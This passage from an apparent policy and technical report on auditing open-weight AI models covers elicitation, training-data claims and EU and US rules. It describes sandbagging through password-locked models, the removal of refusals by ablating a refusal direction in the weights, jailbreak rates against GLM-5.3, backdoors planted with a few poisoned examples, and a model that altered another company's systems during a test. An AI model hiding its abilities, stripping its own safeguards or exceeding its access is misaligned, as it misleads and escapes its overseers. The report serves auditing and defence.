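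Comparing models of different designs is harder. When Martin and Mahoney reanalysed the models from a 2020 contest on predicting accuracy, α ranked networks of the same depth well but could rank them badly when depths were mixed. *Test Accuracy vs. Generalization Gap* (Yang, Theisen and colleagues, 2023) compared 28 such measures on hundreds of language models, and those based on the power law were among the best at predicting quality. More recently, researchers have used α to decide which layers of a model can lose the most weights without much harm.

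All of these measures predict how good a model is overall compared with similar models. None has a threshold below which a model cannot write malware, and a model with an unimpressive average could still be excellent at one dangerous task.

### What a single pass cannot compute

Complexity theory sets limits that hold for any weights. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved that if a transformer has a fixed number of layers and its numerical precision grows only slowly with input length, it can compute in one pass only functions in a class called TC⁰. Circuits with a fixed number of stages can compute these functions.

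Suppose someone hides a ball under one of five cups, shuffles the cups through a long series of moves and asks where the ball is. This problem is outside TC⁰ unless TC⁰ equals NC¹, a class that contains it, and complexity theorists believe the two are different. If they are right, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can answer correctly in one pass for series of every length. The theorem still allows a particular model to handle 50 moves, or a deeper one to handle 500.

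A model can overcome this obstacle by writing out its reasoning. If it can write down where the ball is after each move, every step is easy and the number of steps can grow with the problem. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers allowed to write a number of steps up to some fixed power of the input's length can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that any given model has them. Tools have a similar effect, because a model that can write and run a program does not have to do the computation in its own layers.

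Current models routinely write out long chains of reasoning, and hacking into a network involves many separate steps. An auditor therefore cannot use the limits on what a model can compute in a single forward pass to declare it harmless.

### Proofs about very small models

A more direct approach is to use a model's weights to prove how well it performs. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* for small transformers they trained to find the largest number in a short list. The simplest proof is to run the model on every possible list. For four numbers with 64 possible values each, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, lists.

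Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies, many of which used an understanding of how the model works to avoid checking every case. The shorter proofs could generally guarantee only a lower accuracy, partly because a proof has to allow for the worst case. Each part of the model deviates slightly from the simplified explanation, and a short proof must assume that these errors add up in the most harmful way, although they mostly cancel out in practice.

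These proofs guarantee a minimum accuracy on a precisely defined task, and they would be difficult to scale up to a commercial language model. A safety auditor would also need a different kind of proof, one that guarantees a limit on how well the model can do a loosely defined task, such as "help with a cyberattack". That limit would have to hold for every prompt and for every change that someone might later make to the weights.

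### Why a low score is not a ceiling

In practice, an auditor has to test the model, which requires level 3 or 4 access. Researchers call the work of drawing out a model's full abilities elicitation. If s(M, e) is model M's score on a dangerous task with elicitation method e, then

highest s(M, e) among methods tried ≤ highest s(M, e) among all methods

An audit measures the best performance the auditor could get from the model, which may be below the model's limit. A high score proves that the model can do the task, but a low one may only mean that the auditor didn't find the right method.

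The gap could be large if a developer has trained a model to underperform in tests, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built such models to see how easily an auditor could recover their hidden abilities. For the coding test, they trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker 1-billion-parameter model otherwise. They then tried to restore the hidden ability by fine-tuning the model without the password.

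For tasks with long answers, such as coding and mathematics, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden ability. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, required a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model much less to learn from than a whole solution. Fine-tuning on one kind of problem also unlocked others, including some that the researchers had locked with a different password. When the researchers had no good examples but could recognise good answers, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its better attempts, usually recovered most of the ability.

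These results are good news for auditors who have suitable training examples. Examples that were often wrong, or that the model couldn't imitate well, left part of the ability hidden no matter how many the researchers used. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may therefore be unreliable if a model's hidden skill exceeds that of the people who write the examples. A developer can also hide abilities more thoroughly. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) made locked models using circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal vectors. Better prompts still recovered the hidden answers to multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning recovered the hidden coding ability.

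Someone who holds the weights can also look for signs of sandbagging by adding a little random noise to them. This normally lowers a model's scores. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) reports that it consistently raised the scores of models instructed to do badly, presumably because the noise disrupted the underperformance more than the underlying skill. A higher score is a reason to investigate further, but it does not show how much ability remains hidden, and the absence of a rise does not show that the model is performing as well as it can.

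### What people can add after release

Greenblatt and colleagues count a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. They note that this definition leaves out abilities that a user with the weights could bring out by fine-tuning. Those abilities matter just as much for an open-weight model, because anyone can fine-tune it. Even a thorough attempt to bring out the existing model's abilities does not measure what the model could do with tools, or after a large training run that taught it something new.

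*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) offers a formal way to distinguish bringing out an ability from teaching one, by measuring in bits how much generally useful information a model takes from the fine-tuning data. If a few bits produce a large improvement, the model probably had the ability already, whereas a new skill should require many more. The distinction could help a regulator decide what the developer should have known. It matters less for judging the danger, because a downloader can do either kind of training, though at different costs.

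Giving a model more computation when it is used also raises its score without changing its weights. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured in hours of expert work, that it completes half the time. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unsigned online summary of one study of time horizons, reports a horizon of 3.1 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex on hacking tasks. When the researchers repeated the tasks it had failed with a limit of 10 million tokens each, the horizon rose to 10.5 hours. Some of that gain may come from the second attempt rather than the higher limit, but an attacker can also try a task twice.

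The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July 2026, shortly before the company released the model's weights. One test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a small corporate network. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

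The single success matters more than the average for judging the limit of what the model can do. If the true success rate is one in ten and attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 22 attempts has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. The simulated network had no active defenders, though, and real ones might notice the first few attempts. Attempts are also cheap. In its own tests of earlier open-weight models, AISI estimated that a 100-million-token run cost $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

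A complete lack of success is not conclusive either. On another test, Kimi K3 had to turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working exploits, and it never achieved full control in 41 tasks. Even if those tasks were a random sample of similar ones, its true success rate could be as high as 7%. The agencies also ran only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

What a model can do depends largely on what the attacker gives it. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 had built working one-click exploits for six releases of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each. The researchers had given it security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. A published fix shows where the flaw is, so the result does not mean that the model could have found these flaws unaided. But attackers can read the same fixes, and auditors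 who tested the model without them would have missed the danger.

The weights of a released model don't change, but the software around it keeps improving. A test result therefore becomes less informative over time, even if it was accurate at release.

### Refusals can be removed

A model may also score low because it refuses the task. Developers train models to decline dangerous requests, and for closed models they also use filters, monitoring and account bans. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without those additional safeguards and can also remove the refusals.

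It can take surprisingly little. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They averaged each model's internal vectors on harmful requests and on harmless ones, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference, scaled to length 1, gave a direction r. They then changed every matrix W that adds to the residual stream:

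W′ = W − r rᵀ W

The edit removes the part of the matrix's output along r, so the model can no longer represent refusal in the usual way. Without further training, the edited models mostly stopped refusing and kept nearly all their other abilities.

Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning, on enough data, can also undo the safeguards of any model, so developers can at most make the process burdensome. They point to thousands of open-weight text models that people have already fine-tuned to disable safeguards. Training meant to erase dangerous knowledge goes further than training a model to refuse, but it often leaves the knowledge recoverable, as Zhong and Raghunathan showed with Zephyr-RMU. Leaving the dangerous material out of the original training data may be more durable, at least for some subjects.

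Some recent models have weak safeguards to begin with. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells closed models that compete with GLM, but government testers found similar weaknesses in other models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in AISI and CAISI's tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again. NIST (2026), the US standards agency that includes CAISI, found signs that GLM-5.2 resisted manipulative prompts better than other Chinese open-weight models. It added that users who host a model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, however robust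 they are.

An auditor should therefore measure what an open-weight model can do after someone has removed its refusals. A score that counts refusals as failures describes only the model as released, and an attacker can remove the refusals in an afternoon.

### How far open models are behind closed ones

Tests of closed models give auditors an idea of what to expect from the next open-weight release. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones in cyber capability. For models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

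AISI calculated the gap by finding an earlier closed model with similar scores and counting the months between the two releases. On 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws, GLM-5.2 (June 2026) performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). In longer simulated attacks, it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). AISI considers the second comparison weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated attacks than short tasks. It also could not tell whether models got stuck because they lacked hacking skill or because they lost track of a long task, a problem that better supporting software might solve.

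The estimate probably favours the closed models slightly, because AISI did no special elicitation or optimisation for the open ones. AISI says its setup likely understates the open models' maximum capability a little.

Other measurements give similar gaps. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used Epoch AI's index of cyber tests in October 2026 and found that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier. Epoch AI found that the gap in overall capability has averaged four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, however, compared 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4 to 6 months on those with public questions but 8 to 10 months on those with private ones. One possible reason is that public questions end up in training data, which would make open models look better than they are.

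A gap of a few months is substantial when abilities are growing quickly. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports an AISI estimate from February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks leading models can complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. At that pace, a model 4 to 7 months behind the leader can handle tasks about a third to a half as long.

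AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that two closed OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, broke into Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, in every completed run. Zero Energy has stronger defences than "The Last Ones", and its designers did not plant a way in. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. If open-weight models stay 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, one will be able to do the same by the middle of 2027. AISI cautions, however, that its estimate of the gap does not predict whether open models will match the latest jumps in capability.

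## Checking what developers say about training data

When Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026, it said it had removed cyberattack material from the model's training to limit misuse of the open weights. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company removed the material from both the training text and the reinforcement-learning tasks, while retaining general coding skills. The released model solved 81.0% of the tasks in Moonshot's internal hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained with the material.

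*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes a test in which the model receives the source code and compiled version of a program such as the Linux kernel, with a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. The model passes if it gets the program to run code of its choosing within three attempts.

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives Moonshot's scores for two other models, 33.3% for the older Kimi K3 and 85.7% for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. The four percentages (90.5, 81.0, 33.3 and 85.7) are consistent with solving 19, 17, 7 and 18 tasks out of 21, though the number of tasks could also be a multiple of 21. If there were only 21, the model solved two fewer tasks with the data removed, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

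With the released weights, an outsider can test K3.1 Pro on similar flaws and see whether it scores near 81%. The result will depend heavily on which flaws the tester picks. For example, Kimi K3 solved a third of Moonshot's tasks but never gained full control in the 41 Chrome tasks that UK AISI and CAISI gave it in July. Outsiders cannot rerun the 90.5% version because Moonshot has not released it.

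Moonshot's claim is also narrower than it sounds. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, and Maier reports that the company removed data from mid-training (a stage between the main training on general text and the final tuning) and from reinforcement learning. K3.1 Pro therefore probably inherits much of what Kimi K3 learned about hacking. An auditor can compare the model with Kimi K3, whose weights are public, but subtracting one set of weights from the other doesn't produce a list of the texts Moonshot used, let alone those it left out.

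### Whether a document was in the training data

Membership inference is the attempt to tell from a model's behaviour whether a particular document was in its training data. Training makes a model better at predicting the text it trains on, so the auditor runs the model on the document x and calculates its loss:

loss(x) = −(1/T) Σ log P(token t | earlier tokens)

Here T is the number of tokens. The loss is low when the model assigns high probability to each next token, which may mean that the document was in its training data. Computing the loss requires level 3 access.

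A model can have a low loss on a document it was not trained on. The text may be formulaic and therefore easy to predict, or the training data may have included quotations from it. Auditors can partly correct for this by subtracting another model's loss on the same text, provided that the other model was not trained on it.

In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tried several tests of whether a document was in a model's training data. They used the Pythia models, whose training data is public. In most settings the tests barely beat random guessing, as expected when a model sees most documents only once or a few times among hundreds of billions of tokens. Some studies had reported much better results, but they compared documents written before the model's training with documents written afterwards. A test can separate those two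 groups by their dates and topics without detecting whether the model was trained on them.

In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) object to using these tests as proof. A proof needs a known false positive rate. To calculate one, the auditor would have to know how the model would have scored the document had it not been in the training data, which would require retraining the model without that document.

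Ancestry tests avoid this problem by shuffling hidden units to make substitutes for unrelated models. A publisher can set up a similar comparison by generating, say, 1,000 random strings, placing one chosen at random on its web pages and keeping the other 999 private. If a model later predicts the published string better than all 999 others, the p-value is 1/1,000. This helps only publishers who planned ahead, and the string may have to appear on many pages before a model learns it.

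If a model reproduces a long, distinctive passage word for word, that is strong evidence that the passage was in its training data, though the model may have learned it from a copy outside the original source.

These methods can contradict a developer's claim to have excluded something from the training data, but they cannot confirm it. If K3.1 Pro could recite a detailed account of an exploit that Kimi K3 could not, Moonshot would need to explain how K3.1 Pro learned it. If K3.1 Pro could not recite the account, that would be only weak evidence that it was excluded, because models can recite only a small part of their training data.

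### Rarely trained tokens

A model's embedding table, the lookup table with one row per token, contains some evidence that an auditor can read without running the model. Developers usually build the tokenizer before they train the model, often from different text, so some tokens may hardly ever appear in training. The prediction error changes a token's row only when the token appears in the input. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks each weight slightly at every step. For a token that never appears, only the shrinking remains:

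new row = (1 − ηλ) × old row

Here η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. Donaghy and colleagues exempted the input table of OPEN-1B, a small open model, from weight decay, so an unused row would keep its random starting values. If they had applied decay to the table, with the learning rates and decay strength they used for the model, an unused row would have shrunk to about an eighth of its starting length over the 80,957 training steps. An auditor therefore has to know or guess the training recipe before interpreting a short row.

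*What GPT-OSS Leaks About OpenAI's Training Data* (2025), a blog post, applied this idea to OpenAI's open-weight models, which have a vocabulary of about 201,000 tokens. Roughly 900 of the rows were very short. Most belonged to tokens that OpenAI had reserved for special purposes and that do not appear in ordinary text. Some Chinese phrases typical of adult and gambling websites had unusually long rows, which suggests that the phrases appeared in the training data. They may not have come from those websites, since public code repositories also contain lists of spam phrases.

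This method works for odd phrases that have their own token. A hacking manual consists almost entirely of common tokens, so the embedding table would not show whether Moonshot had removed such a manual from the training data.

### Working backwards from the weight difference

An auditor who has the base model can try to find text that would have produced the observed change in the weights. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called SELECT, which searches a large public collection of text instead of writing the training data from scratch.

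For each text x, SELECT calculates g(x), the direction in which training on that text would push the base model's weights. It then measures how well this push lines up with the actual weight difference:

score(x) = g(x) · ΔW

Suppose a model had only two weights, and fine-tuning changed them by (3, 1). Each text's score is the dot product of that change and the change the text would cause. A text that would change the weights by (1, 0) scores 3, and one that would change them by (−1, 1) scores −2, so the first is a better candidate for having been in the fine-tuning data.

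SELECT picks texts one at a time, taking account of those already picked, so that together they push the weights in the direction in which fine-tuning changed them. Taking the highest-scoring texts works badly because they tend to resemble one another. To reduce computation, SELECT uses only the last layer's weights and compresses each g(x) to 4,096 numbers. For classification tasks, the fine-tuned model also labels each text.

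Morris and colleagues tested the texts SELECT chose by training a new model on them. In the first three tests, SELECT picked 1,000 of 10,000 Wikipedia passages. The real training sets had 10,000 examples.

| What the model learned | Random texts | Texts chosen by SELECT | Real training data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sorting news stories by topic (accuracy) | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| Sorting encyclopedia entries by type (accuracy) | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
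| Judging film reviews (accuracy) | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |
| Predicting web text, Llama 3.2 3B (perplexity, lower is better) | 3.31 | 2.30 | 2.01 |

On the news task, simply taking the highest-scoring texts gave an accuracy of only 48.0%, worse than choosing at random.

SELECT found useful substitutes for the training data rather than the data itself. Morris and colleagues also measured how far the chosen texts were from the real ones in meaning. For the news task, the distance was 1.07, compared with 1.11 for random texts and about 0.69 for the real data. For the Llama model, it was 1.329 with SELECT and 1.331 with random texts, so SELECT improved the new model's predictions without choosing texts noticeably closer to the originals.

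The results improved when Morris and colleagues included some of the real training data in the collection, and improved further as its share rose. An auditor who suspects a developer of using a particular dataset could therefore add it to the search and see whether SELECT favours it. But this requires running and differentiating the models, which goes beyond static reading. A match could also mean only that the suspected dataset resembles the real one.

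Claims about K3.1 Pro's training data would be much harder to check. Moonshot trained it across hundreds of fields, largely by reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts at tasks, and no fixed collection of text corresponds to that kind of training.

Instead of doing such calculations themselves, some researchers have asked an AI model to read the weights. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the middle layers of three small models, one trained on Python code, one on Japanese in Roman letters, and one on English. Claude could do any calculation on the weights but could not run the models. When asked for the training language, it answered "English" in all 15 attempts and was right in five. An earlier study on different models reported that GPT-6 Astra gave six correct answers out of six.

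Claude was much better at finding mechanisms. In all 15 attempts, it identified the part of the model that copies repeated sequences. It did best on questions about training when the weights contained a direct clue. Some of Kundu's other networks, trained to play simple control games, had extra inputs that were always zero. The weight rows for those inputs received no training signal, much like the rows for unused tokens. Claude named the right game in all seven attempts where it mentioned padding or unused inputs, and in none of the 21 where it didn't.

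### Never learned or merely suppressed

An auditor who cannot identify the training texts may still want to know whether a model lacks knowledge of a subject or was trained not to reveal it, since either model can fail a test on that subject. A model trained to refuse questions about the subject or to "unlearn" it may keep most of the knowledge in its weights, as Zephyr-RMU did, while a model trained without any data on the subject has no such knowledge to recover.

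How quickly a model learns a subject it appears not to know can help show whether it was trained on that subject before. The test requires level 4 access, because the auditor fine-tunes the suspect model on the subject and counts how many tokens of text it needs to reach a chosen score. The auditor then does the same with a control model of similar size that certainly never trained on the subject. If the control needs 200 million tokens and the suspect needs 1 million, to take invented figures, the suspect probably had the knowledge already.

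In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models suited to this comparison. They trained some from scratch on ordinary data and others from scratch on data filtered to remove biology text that could help someone make a weapon. One filter flagged documents containing suspicious terms, and a trained classifier then checked those documents. The models trained on filtered data did much worse on questions about the removed material, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities.

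The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times what existing safeguards added after training could withstand. But the models could still use the dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, for example through a search tool.

Filtering also took less than 1% of the computation used for training, according to a 2026 review by Casper and colleagues that shares five authors with *Deep Ignorance*. The filter removed many harmless documents as well. The review cites another study in which filtering was ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss, and notes that developers often don't report how much data they filtered, which makes such results hard to compare. It suggests that filtering works better for whole fields of science than for narrow topics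 or for tendencies such as toxicity.

Hacking knowledge may be particularly hard to filter out of training data because it overlaps so much with ordinary programming and defensive security. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question. According to Maier, Moonshot found that K3.1 Pro's hacking skill rose as post-training grew, and traced the increase to security material in the general data and security tasks in reinforcement learning.

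A relearning test can mislead in both directions. A model with strong general knowledge may learn a new subject quickly even if the developer excluded it from training. A developer could also train a model to resist fine-tuning, which would make hidden knowledge look absent. The control should therefore match the tested model in everything except the disputed data. For K3.1 Pro, the natural control is the version trained without the filtering, which only Moonshot has. K3.1 Pro solves 81% of exploit tasks, so it clearly has the skill, and the open question is how much the filtering reduced it.

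### What training records add

Since 2021, researchers have proposed ways for a developer to prove how it trained a model. In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia and colleagues propose that the developer save checkpoints (intermediate versions of the model), along with the training settings and the order of the data. A verifier repeats the training for some of the intervals between checkpoints and accepts the record if the results are close enough to the saved checkpoints.

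The verifier cannot demand an exact match because computers round their sums, and different chips add numbers in different orders. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Allowing for such differences also makes cheating possible, and researchers later forged records that passed the check.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) proposed protocols for proof of training data in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. The verifier repeats parts of the training and also checks whether each checkpoint is unusually good at predicting the data it was supposedly just trained on. This caught the known forgeries of the earlier method. The developer has to keep detailed records and show the verifier its data, and the verifier needs the compute to repeat some of the training. Donaghy and colleagues object that both approaches are only probabilistic,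 so they can miss a backdoor planted with a few extra examples.

OPEN-1B, which Donaghy and colleagues at Gensyn released in September 2026, removes the need for a tolerance. Their software performs every sum in a fixed order, so an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA chip and an Apple chip produce the same bits. The order of the training data doesn't depend on the number of machines. They published the data, the code, a checkpoint every 100 steps and a hash for every step. An auditor can replay a step on a single computer, and if even one bit of the result differs, the hash won't match.

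A step in the main part of the run processes 4.7 million tokens. At the speed Donaghy and colleagues measured, replaying one step would take about 15 minutes on a single H100, a data-centre chip, and replaying the whole run would take about 2.4 years. They therefore propose that many independent auditors check different steps. Complete coverage matters because a dishonest developer might tamper with only one step. An auditor who replayed 1,000 of the 80,957 steps, chosen at random, would have a 1.2% chance of checking the altered one.

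A full replay would prove that the published data and code produced the weights. An auditor could then search the roughly 332 million documents in the data to check a claim that the developer excluded something. The run also leaves little room for a backdoor hidden in the random numbers, such as those Goldwasser and colleagues describe, because every random choice follows from a single published seed, 42. But a replay does not show that the data is harmless, because every hash would still match if someone had poisoned a web page before Gensyn collected it.

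Exact reproducibility is expensive. Training took 29.5 days on 48 H100s, about five times as long as it would have with standard optimised software. The model is also fairly weak, partly because Donaghy and colleagues could afford only 400 billion training tokens. It averages 25.4 on a set of standard tests, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B, which trained on ten times as much text. Auditors also depend on Gensyn's proprietary library of reproducible operations.

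Checking Moonshot's comparison would take much less than exact reproducibility, which nobody can now add to K3.1 Pro. Moonshot could let a government institute test both versions on a larger set of flaws. If the scores stayed at 90.5% and 81.0% on 210 tasks, a gap that large would arise by chance only about one time in 200. To confirm that the missing data caused the gap, the institute would also need training records showing that nothing else differed between the two versions.

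## What laws and government reviews ask of open-weight developers

Moonshot doesn't have to show anyone its unfiltered version of K3.1 Pro or its training records unless a law gives somebody the right to see them. The European Union has come closest to creating such a right. Under American rules, companies are mostly asked for documents, and US government testers have studied Chinese models mainly by downloading the weights and running them.

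### Europe's duties and the open-source exemption

The EU's AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model that generates language normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations, about what a model with a billion parameters needs. The Act also applies to companies outside the EU that make a model available there, and the Commission says this includes offering it for download, so a Chinese company that uploads such a model to Hugging Face has to comply.

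The European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text as of July 2026, requires every developer to document how it trained and tested its model and to give regulators this documentation on request. Developers must also tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content.

A developer that publishes its weights, architecture and usage information under a free licence is exempt from the first two duties. If it is based outside the EU, it doesn't need to appoint a representative there either. The Commission reasons that open models already provide transparency, but the waived documents describe training and testing, which an auditor cannot read from the weights. The training summary is still compulsory, though an auditor has few ways to check it using the weights.

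The exemption ends when a model has "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer has to supply the number of operations, because it isn't in the weight file. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, and can argue that the model is less capable than the number suggests.

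Moonshot's original Kimi K2 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, according to the estimate from its technical report, so the presumption does not cover it. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The criteria, listed in Annex XIII, include benchmark results and the number of parameters. An outsider who has only the weights can supply both, so independent tests could matter most in this part of the Act.

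*Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the developer of a systemic-risk model to evaluate it with state-of-the-art tools and to carry out and document adversarial testing, meaning deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. The developer must also reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

Developers can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter applies only to the few companies with systemic-risk models. The code's commitment to guard a model's weights ends when the developer publishes them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, it also doesn't apply to a model less capable than one anybody can download. Each stronger open-weight release therefore frees some closed developers from the commitment.

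Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that break these rules. Developers of models that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025, such as DeepSeek R1, have until August 2, 2027 to bring those models into compliance.

### Companies that modify someone else's model

Most open-weight models on Hugging Face are modified versions of other models. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Even then, they have to document only the changes and the new training data.

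A third of Kimi K2's training compute is about 10²⁴ operations, or roughly 5 trillion tokens of further training. The mathematics model Llemma just passes the one-third mark, with 37.5% of Llama 2's training compute, but few fine-tunes come close.

The guideline spares small developers a lot of paperwork, but it also leaves out the people an auditor would most want to ask about a backdoor. Lelle needed only 15 to 23 poisoned examples to plant a reliable trigger, and someone could add that many to a fine-tune without noticeably changing its cost. A description of the changes and the new data would be very useful to an auditor interpreting a weight difference, but almost nobody who fine-tunes a model has to write one.

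The guidelines are not binding. The Commission says it will base its enforcement on them, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### What the Commission can demand to see

Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, to evaluate a model directly, either to check compliance when the documents it has requested are insufficient or to investigate the risks of a systemic-risk model. The office can appoint independent experts and fine a developer that refuses access.

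Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which the European Commission adopted in July 2026, the Commission can ask for access to the weights, the source code, and the servers that host the model. It can also ask to inspect and change the model's internal state while the model runs, and to use everything the developer's employees can use. It can make the developer switch off logging so that the developer cannot see which tests the Commission runs.

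For an open-weight model, the Commission could get some of this by downloading the weights and testing them in private on its own hardware. The regulation also gives it access to things the developer kept, such as source code and internal tools. The regulation's examples, which are not exhaustive, do not include training data or sibling models such as the unfiltered K3.1 Pro. Moonshot could argue that K3.1 Pro is a different model from the one it placed on the market.

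In an emergency, the Commission can act before it finishes an investigation and order a developer to keep a model off the market. Such an order would be a strong measure against a hosted service. If the weights were already public, it could stop the developer from distributing them but could not recall copies that others have already downloaded.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus, but the official text marks no changes to Articles 51, 53 or 92. According to CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026), the amendments give the AI Office sole oversight of an AI system when the same company made both the system and the model behind it. The office would therefore solely oversee Moonshot's own chatbot in the EU, but not another company's product built on Moonshot's weights.

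### The American federal reviews

The pre-release review of frontier models that the US government ordered in June 2026 is voluntary. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported in August that American open-weight models were exempt and that the White House had no plans to publish the review's framework. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) treats the exemption as covering Chinese open-weight models as well. Because the framework is secret, outsiders can't tell what evidence the reviewers ask for.

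The exemption can cover one version of a model but not another. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 is closed, but MacCarthy notes that in August Meta planned to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. The newer version would be exempt from review, even though version 1.1 had altered another company's systems after a contractor's mistake gave it internet access during a security test.

The government has stronger tools for closed models because their developers can shut off all access to them, which a developer can't do once it has published the weights. On June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, recounts that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality and switched both models off worldwide.

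A second voluntary arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dates from September 29. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. The minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the companies must choose auditors before they know the standards. Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI have all released open-weight models, but the commitments concern how a company manages its risks. None of the six companies is Chinese.

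### State laws and the revenue threshold

Three states have gone further than the federal government by making some duties compulsory. The Paypers (2026), in *New York RAISE Act*, and the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describe the main requirements:

| Law | Main requirements | Timing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | A published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
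| New York RAISE Act | A published safety framework, reports of critical incidents within 72 hours | In force from January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Duties similar to the other two, plus a yearly independent audit | In force from the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 |

California and New York require developers to explain in writing how they handle risk and to report when something goes wrong. Illinois will be the first state to require an outsider to check a large developer's work. These requirements are the same whether or not the weights are public.

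The laws apply to large developers, and many companies that publish weights are too small to be covered. New York's duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Z.ai had $105 million in revenue in 2025 and will pass the threshold in 2028 if its revenue keeps doubling every year, as it has since 2022. Alibaba is already far above it. California's law covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, over 30 times the estimated training compute for Kimi K2.

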